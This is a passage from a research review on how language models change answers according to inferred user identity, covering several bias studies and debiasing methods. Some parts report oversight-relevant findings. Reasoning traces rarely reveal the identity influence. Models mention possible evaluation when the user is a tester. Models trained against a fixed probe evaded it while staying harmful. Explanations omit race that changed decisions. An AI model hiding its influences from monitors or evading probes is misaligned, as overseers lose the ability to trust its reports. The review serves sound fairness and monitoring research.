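Whether the user is worse off depends on the request. Someone with money who asks for "a flight" may well prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell. But a wealthy user who asks for the cheapest flight and gets an expensive one didn't get what they asked for. The agents also rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

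The researchers also varied what the agents could read. The table shows how many dollars more the recommended flights cost for wealthy users, averaged over the four requests.

| Information available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 198 | 107 | 177 |
| Profile without finances | 4 | −11 | 17 |
| Profile without employment | 224 | 117 | 197 |
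| All ten emails | 59 | 23 | 91 |
| Up to two emails | 248 | 68 | 175 |
| Email subject lines only | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Two of the ten emails concerned finances, and one of these mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. When Gemini could open only two emails, it chose both financial ones in 97% of trials. Reading the rest of the inbox seems to have weakened the effect of the financial emails.

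The experiment can't show how well hiding users' finances would work for real users, because its design guaranteed that hiding them would look effective. The 32 users cover every combination of the five characteristics equally, so a wealthy Alex is as likely to be an hourly worker as an executive. Once the finances are hidden, nothing left in the profile indicates wealth. Real users' jobs and neighborhoods do indicate it, and an agent could use them as proxies, just as the hiring system in the earlier example used the applicant's school.

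A model can have information about a user and make little use of it. GPT-5-nano found the financial details, but its flight recommendations for rich and poor users differed by only $13. Wealth is not usually a protected attribute, and all the users had the same name, so the study doesn't show how these agents would treat people of different races.

### Users whom the model recognizes

A model can know more about a famous user than the user's profile states. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *User awareness in frontier models* using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives the model the email address of the logged-in account. They invented accounts for 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities outside AI, and ordinary Americans. A memory file gave each user's name and employer or occupation.

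Claude did the same four tasks for each identity. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question, graded another answer from 1 to 10, and responded to borderline requests such as how to create a convincing hoax "for educational purposes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Sonnet 5 did the other tasks.

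Most average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known people in AI lowered Claude's confidence in its own actions by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points and its grades by 0.11 points out of 10. Unknown people with the same employers had smaller effects in the same direction. The celebrities had almost no effect on Claude's confidence in its actions, at least with its reasoning turned off, so fame alone doesn't explain the result.

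Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often than average. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. On average, Claude refused well-known people in AI outright about as often as it refused ordinary users.

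The figures for suspicion are less certain than those for confidence. Random variation alone would typically shift one person's suspicion rate by nearly 3 points, compared with less than half a point for confidence. Askell's result also depended on which email address the researchers used: suspicion was 11 points lower with her published address and 3.3 points lower with an invented Anthropic one.

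The researchers then tested 24 models from six families with Askell and four unknown people. With Askell as the user, 22 models were less confident in their own actions than with ordinary Gmail users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Most also gave lower grades. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Claude, but the evidence comes from one famous person. When the researchers ran GLM-5.2 with all 280 identities, people working on AI safety again had many of the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ranked second. Employers therefore matter too, and the exact ranking of individuals probably means little.

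A developer is unlikely to have trained a model to doubt itself when Askell is the user, and Zhong and colleagues think the behavior is almost certainly an accident of training. If they are right, user-conditioned behavior can arise without anyone choosing the attribute or writing examples about it. Developers who only look for conditioning on a list of protected attributes would miss it. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether pretraining or later training produced the effect.

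These results aren't evidence about race, gender or any other protected attribute. The researchers chose the identities by fame and employer and didn't compare results by race or gender. A model may react to Askell because it learned about her from its training text, but it has learned nothing in particular about an ordinary user named Tyrone. After the researchers removed random variation, Claude's confidence varied across ordinary users with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. That doesn't rule out a small racial gap, and these tasks are very different from medical or salary advice.

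### Influence that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad behavior. In the main experiment, another model searched this reasoning for references to the user's identity. It found such references in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials, even though the researchers had selected the identities with the most extreme effects.

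When Askell was the user, her identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning traces from GLM-4.6 and 30% of those from Claude Opus 4.5, both older models. The rate was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, even though their answers still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. For some of the commercial models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which might have omitted a brief mention of the user.

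Another test avoids that problem by turning the reasoning off. Claude's average loss of confidence with well-known people in AI was still 80% to 83% as large, so most of the effect didn't depend on written reasoning. When the memory file instead described an unknown Anthropic employee as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behavior, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points with reasoning but only 1.7 without it. For some of these employees, Claude discussed the possibility of an evaluation in 48% of its responses. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the effect of a stated job, but would usually miss the effect of a recognized name.

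## Whether the inferred identity or the wording moves the response

Zhong and colleagues could attribute the changes in Claude's answers to the person it was serving because little else differed between their trials. The effects of many cues are harder to isolate. Dialect, for example, changes the wording of a request as well as providing evidence about who wrote it.

### Two routes from a cue to a response

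The model takes the inference route when it infers that the user probably belongs to a group and bases its answer on that inference. On the wording route, the answer depends on the words, topic or reading level, without any inference about the user's group. Only the inference route involves hidden user modeling, because the model acts on a conclusion about the user that the user never stated.

A model that responds only to wording can still harm the same people. Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor 10 percentage points less often after any conversation about job hunting, and that 30% of Black users but only 20% of White users have had one. Black users then get that recommendation 1 percentage point less often on average than White users, even though the model never used race. Safety fine-tuning that taught the model never to act on race would not change this gap.

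Researchers can test whether the inferred group or the wording changes the response by signaling the same group with very different wording. If the inferred group matters most, the answers should change in similar ways. Researchers can also keep the wording the same and change the inference inside the model.

### Different cues for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues did the first kind of test on a large scale. They expanded 501 questions from Kearney and colleagues into 14,440 requests about symptoms, starting salaries and the law, then added four kinds of cue to produce their 14.8 million prompts. The first two cues, names and stated identities, appeared in a line of simulated memory, such as "User is a Black male". The third was an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White user. The fourth was dialect. GPT-5 nano translated the request itself, and a native speaker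 of African American English checked all 546 translated pieces and corrected two. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 had to answer with yes, no or a number.

For each request $q$, cue $c$ and group $g$, the researchers calculated how far the cue moved the average answer:

$$s_q(c,g) = \bar{y}_q(c,g) - \bar{y}_q(\text{no cue}).$$

They then correlated these shifts across requests. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group, and about 0.98 between cues of the same kind for different groups. The kind of cue therefore mattered much more than the group it signaled. A memory line with a typically Black name changed the answers in almost the same way as one with a typically White name, which means that much of the change probably came from adding any name.

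Names and stated identities produced fairly similar shifts, with a correlation of 0.84. The shifts from dialect correlated less with those from the other cues, at about 0.49. Some of that difference may be noise, because the dialect averages contain only one to three answers per request, compared with at least a hundred for names, and noisy averages correlate less. Conversely, every shift is calculated by subtracting the same no-cue average, so chance variation in that average makes the shifts look more alike than they are.

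The gap between Black and White users also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the gap pointed in opposite directions for at least two cues. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users received the favorable answer about 4% less often than White users with one cue and 2% more often with another. Gender gaps also reversed in eight of the nine. An auditor who tested for racial gaps with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32% of the time.

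Some of these reversals are very slight, however. Tonneau and colleagues required that the two cues' confidence intervals not overlap, but not that both gaps differ significantly from zero. GPT-5.2's salary advice counts as a reversal even though, with the cue least favorable to Black users, the model suggested salaries only 0.1% lower for them than for White users. Across all cues, models and tasks, average outcomes for Black users were within 8% of those for White users. The dialect comparison is also less direct than the others because its "White" version is the plain request with no cue.

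Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues in seven tuned models, with more than 10 million responses, and found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96. This need not contradict Tonneau and colleagues' result, because they correlated shifts from a baseline, while Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. The answers depend mostly on the question. In the salary task, for example, a software engineer should earn more than a cashier whatever the cue, so the correlations between cues all exceeded 0.98.

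Weeber and colleagues tested for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute, and the results depended heavily on the cue. They found differences in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the cue was a real conversation history, and in only 1 when it was a name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). In only 2 of the 9 combinations where histories produced differences, another cue led to exactly the same conclusions about which groups differed.

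Stated identities had the widest effects in these finished models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety fine-tuning teaches models to ignore stated identities and leaves implicit cues untouched. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a stated identity as a request for a tailored answer, which would make some of the differences less worrying. They didn't test base models, so the effects of stated identities could have been larger before fine-tuning.

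Weeber and colleagues also conclude that models do not appear to connect names and conversations with their internal representations of stated identities. Their evidence is only behavioral, however, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probe results suggest that models do make the connection for names. That connection may have little effect on the models' answers.

### How much the inferred race explains

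Tonneau and colleagues measured the inference route by asking each model to guess the race of the user behind each prompt. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue signaled a Black user, averaged over the three tasks. The ranges cover different lists of names or collections of conversations.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
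| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It recommended salaries about 8% lower to users who wrote in African American English. Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that a cue can change answers through its linguistic form alone. That is plausible, but OLMo 2 also failed to identify a third of the users who *stated* that they were Black, so it may be bad at guessing race when asked. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes detected race from names even in a smaller OLMo 2.

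The researchers then used a regression to estimate how strongly the answers were related to inferred race and to wording. Leaving out the terms for "Unknown" guesses and prompts without a cue, it has the form

$$y = \beta_I I + \beta_C C + \beta_R R + \alpha_q + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $I$ is 1 if the model guessed that the user was Black, and $C$ is 1 if the cue signaled a Black user. $R$ is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text. Each request has its own constant, $\alpha_q$, so the regression compares only versions of the same request. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

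For GPT-5.2's salary advice, a guess of "Black" instead of "White" went with a recommendation $1,239 higher. Each additional reading grade went with one $254 lower. Dialect lowered the reading grade by about 0.655, so a rough split of its effect is

$$\text{inferred race: } 0.097 \times 1{,}239 \approx 120$$

$$\text{reading level: } (-0.655) \times (-254) \approx 166$$

The wording route accounts for $166 of the $286, or 58%. Both routes *raise* the recommended salary, but together they add only about 0.3% of a typical recommendation. Another $238 is associated with the cued race itself after controlling for the model's guess and the reading grade, and the regression can't assign that amount to either route.

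This split is only illustrative. For any one request, the reading grade varies only because the cue changes. Adding an earlier conversation raises it by about five grades, so the $254 may largely reflect the presence of a conversation history rather than simpler language. When Tonneau and colleagues fitted a regression to the dialect prompts alone, the coefficients were larger, at $6,214 for inferred race and −$1,954 per grade. The split would then be roughly $600 to $1,280. However, that regression had no separate constant for each request, so it also compared jobs that pay differently.

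The relative influence of wording and inferred identity also differed by task. Reading level significantly predicted the response in all nine combinations of model and task, and inferred race did so in seven. The exceptions were GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice, where inferred race had almost no relationship with the answer.

### Why a model's guess is weak evidence

All these estimates of the inference route depend on the models' guesses about users, which Tonneau and colleagues collected in separate prompts. These prompts described the task as research annotation, told the model that most texts contained demographic cues, and asked for a best guess even when the signals were weak. A model might make an inference under these instructions that it would not make while answering a salary question.

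The error can also go the other way. In an earlier study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, models almost never named the race that probes had detected. *Stereotype or Personalization?* reports a similar problem with chatbot recommendations, which reflected users' racial identity whether the cues were explicit or implicit, but the chatbots did not mention this influence.

Even an accurate guess would not prove that the inference changed the answer. Names also signal social class, and the regression doesn't control for that. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses are not direct evidence of internal representations or causes.

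### The topic of an earlier conversation

Models seem to infer surprisingly little about users from real conversations, where users would normally reveal themselves. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed about 34,500 real conversations before questions from the set by Kearney and colleagues and had Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answer the questions. Kearney and colleagues had mostly reported the direction of differences between groups, so the new study measured how large the differences were.

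The differences between groups were small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two most different groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. For yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. The gap between two individual conversations could be as large as $20,000 or 50 points, so something other than the user's group must explain most of the variation.

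Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models could identify the groups. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed seven attributes from the conversations, but only its guesses of gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always choosing the most common group. Probes of Llama and Gemma usually did better than this baseline in some of the later layers, but their accuracy was low.

Real text can still reveal its author. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen and colleagues applied probes trained on role-played conversations to comments by real Reddit users and identified the writer's gender 89.5% of the time. People may reveal more about themselves on Reddit than in the conversations Neplenbroek and colleagues used, which had prescribed openings such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry.

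Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted regressions on users' demographics and the topic, emotions, politeness and readability of each conversation. Topic was generally the best predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. For no obvious reason, users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

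Comparing topic and group directly gives the same result. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic received salaries that differed by almost $1,500. Some of that difference may come from details within a topic, since this comparison used only broad categories. Changing the topic added $173 to $184 to the difference, while changing the group added only $3 to $14.

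Topics can act as proxies for demographic groups because groups tend to discuss different things. Younger users, for example, talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Topic explains much of the variation between conversations, but much less of the small gaps between groups. Adding topic to Neplenbroek and colleagues' regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 14%, which is too little to support their claim that topic is the primary driver of demographic bias.

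An effect of topic doesn't always rule out the inference route either. A model that recommends a higher salary after a conversation about luxury travel may have inferred that the user is rich. The study measured education and employment but not wealth, so it could not check this. The effect of discussing pets on medical advice is a better example of the wording route, because it's hard to think of an inference about the user that would explain it.

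### Changing the inference and keeping the words

Steering allows a cleaner test than comparing cues does. The blog post *What gives you away* applies this to emojis. Its author made 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature, such as slang or punctuation, and measured how a probe's readings of Llama 3.2 3B changed. Adding one emoji changed the gender reading from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages and never from female to male.

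In one example, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the inferred gender to female, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the model's activations toward male while keeping the emoji removed the extra focus on anxiety. If the model had reacted only to the emoji, steering along a pure gender direction should have made little difference.

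That is the right kind of evidence that the inferred identity moves the response, but it comes from a single conversation with a very small model. The direction may also represent more than the user's gender. The same probe scores "My husband and I" as slightly more male than "My wife and I", apparently because it responds to gendered words as well as to the user's gender.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model can recognize a demographic group without stereotyping it. They switched off internal features of Gemma 2 9B that contributed to stereotypes about race, gender and professions. The stereotypes weakened, but the model linked names to demographic groups about as well as before. Recognition and stereotyping therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms, so training could in principle change how a model uses an inference without removing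 it.

### Inferences that affect only some answers

In August 2026, the same blogger tested whether this happens in GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The models readily produced stereotypes in fiction. When asked to write stories about characters known only by their names, they gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed each of them earned $4,000 a month.

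To check whether the models make such inferences about users at all, the blogger invented two users whose conversations suggested different social classes. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the blogger then asked the model to estimate their incomes. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, but its salary recommendations were $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of less than 2%. Claude showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but pointed to Aspen and boarding school as clues.

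Requests for recommendations gave a different result. The model recommended more romance novels to a user who wrote "hii" with a smiling emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers to one who asked bluntly for a book. When asked afterwards, it described the first user as probably a woman. Travel suggestions also focused more on safety and wellness for users who seemed female, and more on surfing and nightlife for users who seemed male.

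The blogger hypothesizes that post-training has left these associations in place but changed when they may influence an answer. Choosing a novel based on the user's gender or class can pass for personalization, but basing salary or medical advice on them would look like discrimination. If the hypothesis is right, safety fine-tuning teaches models when it is acceptable to use such inferences.

The evidence for this is thin. The salary result comes from one pair of invented users, and Gemini was asked about their incomes after it gave the advice, so it may not have inferred them before answering. The wording itself might also explain why a cheerful emoji leads to romance novel recommendations, without any inference about the user's identity. The medical test consisted of 40 responses to users with chest symptoms, all of which advised taking the symptoms seriously. Nearly any competent answer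 would do that, so the test was unlikely to show a difference.

Larger studies support parts of the hypothesis. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* concludes that behavioral tests underestimate the demographic associations inside models. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which tests how well models infer users' preferences from past conversations, provides some evidence that models rely on group stereotypes in matters of taste. Leading models were right 48.9% of the time when a user's preferences matched a stereotype and 33% when they went against one. But *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech-based models made only limited use of the age and gender cues in a user's voice to personalize their answers.

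Other results don't fit the proposed boundary. The blogger saw little effect on career or salary advice. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5's career suggestions changed with the user's sport, and Nair and colleagues found that salary recommendations changed with stated caste or religion. Weeber and colleagues tested older models and found significant group differences in 10 of 18 comparisons for medical advice but only 3 of 18 for writing about political issues.

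A simpler explanation requires no learned rule about discrimination. A salary question that specifies the job, city and experience leaves little for a guess about the user to influence, while a request for "a book" leaves almost everything open. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask for salary advice without describing the job, and for a book while describing the user's tastes in detail. If salary advice still barely changed with the user's apparent class while book suggestions still followed apparent gender, the blogger's hypothesis would look much stronger. Running the same requests on the base models would show whether post-training had created the difference.

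## Methods meant to remove the conditioning, and how to test them

A developer who wants Tyrone to get the same advice as everyone else can edit his message before the model receives it, tell the model to ignore who he is, train the model on matched examples, or change its activations while it writes the answer. Each method has narrowed some gaps, mostly in tests that resembled the data used to build it.

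### Removing identity from the request

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits the user's request. A program finds stated identities, such as "I am a high school student", and a language model classifies each one as relevant or irrelevant to the question. The system deletes the irrelevant ones, and the chatbot answers the remaining text. Optionally, the chatbot then adapts the style of its answer to the user, and the system discards the adapted version if its meaning has changed.

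Zhang and colleagues tried this on three models with 18 identities and four sets of questions, and measured how far each identity's score was from the average across all identities. On questions about common misconceptions, the average distance for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.89 to 0.15 percentage points. They report an average reduction of 77%, although a simple average over the twelve combinations of model and question set is about 69%. Llama's scores on the edited questions were nearly the same as its scores on questions that had never mentioned an identity.

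Most of this reduction follows from the design, because the edited questions become nearly identical. Whether the system deletes the right words matters more. People who checked 500 edited questions agreed with 98.8% of the edits. In one of the errors, the system deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

The system handles only stated identities, and Zhang and colleagues leave writing style and earlier conversations to future work. Extending it to names would be fairly easy, since most questions make sense without a signature. Dialect is much harder because its grammar carries part of the meaning. In African American English, "I be dizzy in the morning" means that the user is regularly dizzy then. Changing it to "I am dizzy in the morning" could make a recurring symptom look like a single episode. Sharma's proposal to rewrite revealing messages in standard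 English would face the same problem.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

Instructions require fewer resources than a separate editing system, but they had mixed effects in the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) applies a stricter standard by testing whether a model told to ignore race and gender gives the answer it would have given without that information.

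The researchers wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that combined four races with two genders, and a ninth "blind" version that mentioned neither. They measured the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" to "no". The table shows the average distance between a model's answers when race and gender were stated and its blind answers.

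| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only the blind version, placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The odds differ by a factor of about 3.8 at a distance of 1.34, and by a factor of about 235 at a distance of 5.46.

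These distances don't measure discrimination directly. An instruction that makes a model say "yes" more often to everyone increases the distance without creating a gap between groups. The first three instructions partly reduced the gaps, although both models still favored Black people. A large change in the odds may also not change the decision. If the log-odds of "yes" rise from 5 to 14, for example, its probability only rises from 99.3% to nearly 100%.

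A better method was to let the model consult a copy of itself in a new conversation. The model removes race and gender from the scenario, sends the rest to the copy, and receives its answer. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. Gendered pronouns remained in 33% of GPT-4.1's edited scenarios and 78% of Qwen's. Christian and Mazor therefore also supplied the copy's answer to a correctly edited scenario. Both models usually adopted that answer, and neither still significantly favored any group. The copy can't react to information it never receives, but someone still has to remove that information, and dialect is as hard to remove here as in the method by Zhang and colleagues.

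In another experiment in the same study, the models chose a side in disputes between the user and someone else. The copy judged the same disputes but was not told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% of the time when it sided against them. Access to this blind answer reduced the favoritism toward users but did not end it.

Instructions can also seem to work because they stop the model from making useful decisions. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested small models on hiring decisions in which only the applicant's name indicated race. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised the paper's measure of unequal treatment from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that the employer didn't support affirmative action lowered the measure to zero,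 because Gemma rejected every applicant.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions worked in short hiring prompts but failed in more realistic ones. When they added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity.

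### Training a model to treat dialects alike

Training can target dialect bias without rewriting the user's text. A model is counterfactually fair if it gives the same judgment when only the identity cue changes. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B toward counterfactual fairness with the tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues had used.

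They first asked three tuned models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the standard English versions more favorably. The gaps were usually larger when a model rated both versions of a tweet side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. In side-by-side ratings, naming the dialects increased the gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. If training had taught these models to be careful with explicit labels, one would expect the gaps to shrink, although the labels named the dialect and not the writer's race.

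The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 80% of the tweet pairs, using the rating it had given each standard English tweet as the correct rating for both versions. When Llama rated tweets one at a time, this training reduced the effect size for about half of the 12 traits but increased it for several others, including intelligence and aggression. In side-by-side comparisons, the effect size fell for four traits and rose for eight, mostly by small amounts.

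The training examples contained only single ratings, so Llama may have learned to give matching numbers in that format without changing how it compares writers. The measure could also explain some of the increases. Kondapally and colleagues used Cohen's $d$, calculated as

$$d = \frac{\text{average difference between the paired ratings}}{\text{standard deviation of those differences}}.$$

Suppose the average difference is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so $d$ is 0.5. If training lowers both to 0.2, $d$ doubles to 1 even though the average difference has shrunk. To know how often this happened, one would also need the average differences.

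The ratings concern the content of a quoted tweet, so the study doesn't show whether such training would change the medical advice Llama gives to a user who writes in dialect.

### Erasing a direction

Methods that work inside the model try to remove the information about identity from its activations. Setting the activations along one direction to zero, as Yan and colleagues did, is called a projection. A gentler version moves everyone to the same neutral value. For a direction $u$ of length 1 and a neutral value $b$, it calculates

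$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose a model has only two activations and four users. The average activations are (3, 0) for group A and (1, 0) for group B, so the groups differ along $u = (1, 0)$, and the midpoint along $u$ is $b = 2$.

| User | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | A | (3, −2) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | B | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | B | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

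Before the edit, a linear probe can separate the groups perfectly using the first number. Afterwards, that number is the same for everyone and the groups have the same average. A linear probe then does best by giving every user a 50% probability of belonging to A, because any weight on the second number that improves the prediction for user 1 worsens it equally for user 2. But a classifier that squares the second number gets 4 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B, so it still identifies the group every time.

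*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit to a model's activations that achieves linear guardedness, meaning that no linear probe can recover the chosen attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that linear guardedness doesn't make the activations independent of the attribute, so nonlinear classifiers may still recover it. It also distinguishes erasing an attribute across all the data from erasing it within each category of a task. For example, two groups could have the same average activations overall but differ in one direction on health questions and in the opposite direction on salary questions.

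*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) documented this problem in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, before modern chatbots existed. An earlier method had removed the "she"-to-"he" direction from the embeddings of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could use such associations to favor men without any direct information about gender, as the hiring system in the earlier example did with the applicant's school.

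*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that training against a classifier has a similar weakness. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small network to detect the sentiment of tweets, while a second network, the adversary, was trained to predict the writer's race from the first network's activations. The race labels came mostly from dialect. Training rewarded the first network for making the adversary fail, and the adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, about chance. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the same activations, was right 56% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on new tweets. Without adversarial training, a classifier reached 64.5%, so the training had removed some of the information about race, but less than the adversary's accuracy suggested.

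Newer methods target nonlinear information as well. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to produce a new version of the activations that is statistically independent of the attribute. A second network must reconstruct the original activations from this version and the attribute's label, which discourages the first from discarding other information. On short biographies, a classifier trained on the new version predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while another predicted profession with 74% accuracy. With the two versions of the best earlier method, accuracy for profession was only 56% and 61% at a similar level of erasure.

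The mathematical guarantee assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. When it isn't, no method can remove the attribute completely without also losing some of what is worth keeping. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, partly for this reason.

### Editing race out of hiring decisions

Imperfect erasure may still be enough to change a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from short decision prompts. Then, while four open models screened real résumés, they moved the activations to the midpoint along those directions at every layer and token. The race and gender gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every realistic setting, and usually below 1 point, even though the résumés looked very different from the prompts used to compute the directions.

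The edit, which the researchers built from name-based cues, also worked when colleges signaled race. They replaced the names on the résumés with membership in a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black, signaled Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory signaled white ones. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap. This is stronger evidence than Cook and Kazinnik's heatmaps that models connect colleges with race, because the edit changed the models' decisions and the study used four colleges, paired by city and roughly by academic standing.

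The edit had side effects. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, the share of candidates whom Gemma 3 12B would interview rose from 53.5% to 67%. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group's rate would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably also made this model more lenient in general.

Race directions don't always carry over so well. Nguyen and Tan searched Gemma 2B for a set of directions that would reproduce the effect of changing an applicant's name. Averaging the activations along these directions reduced bias by 37% to 57%. Directions from university admissions also worked for hiring, but they could fail when the prompt's format changed or the prompt stated the applicant's race. The models were much smaller than those Karvonen and Marks used, and the edit changed only one layer and token position. These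 differences may explain why the edit was more fragile.

The correction for names didn't reliably carry over to stated race. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a correction for stated identities won't carry over to names.

### Training against a probe

An edit has to run every time someone uses the model. A developer could instead fine-tune the model against a probe until the probe no longer detects the unwanted property. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this with harmful and dishonest responses. At each step, the model generated responses, the probe scored the activations, and training lowered the score while limiting other changes.

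When the probe stayed fixed during training, the models learned to avoid detection. Their activations moved to the side that the probe classified as harmless, but the harmfulness of their answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe after each training step reduced harmfulness substantially and raised another model's honesty from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

The property was still easy to detect afterwards. New linear probes trained on the finished models ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% and 89% in the original models. For dishonesty, the rate was 98% to 99%. The researchers welcome this because developers can keep monitoring the models. But it also means that behavior can improve a great deal while the representation remains, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues.

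The method may not work as well for a user's race. The probes in this study detected a property of the model's own response, which training can replace with a better one, but the cues to a user's race remain in the prompt. The method also doesn't specify what the model should do instead. One retrained model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced disrupted text. A model trained only to keep a probe from detecting race could similarly become vague with users whose messages suggest their race.

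### A test protocol

A good test would start before the correction, with researchers giving the same requests to the base and tuned models and, preferably, to checkpoints saved after each training stage. They would also change a fact that should affect the answer, such as adding severe pain to the weight-loss question, to check that the base model responds to the prompt at all.

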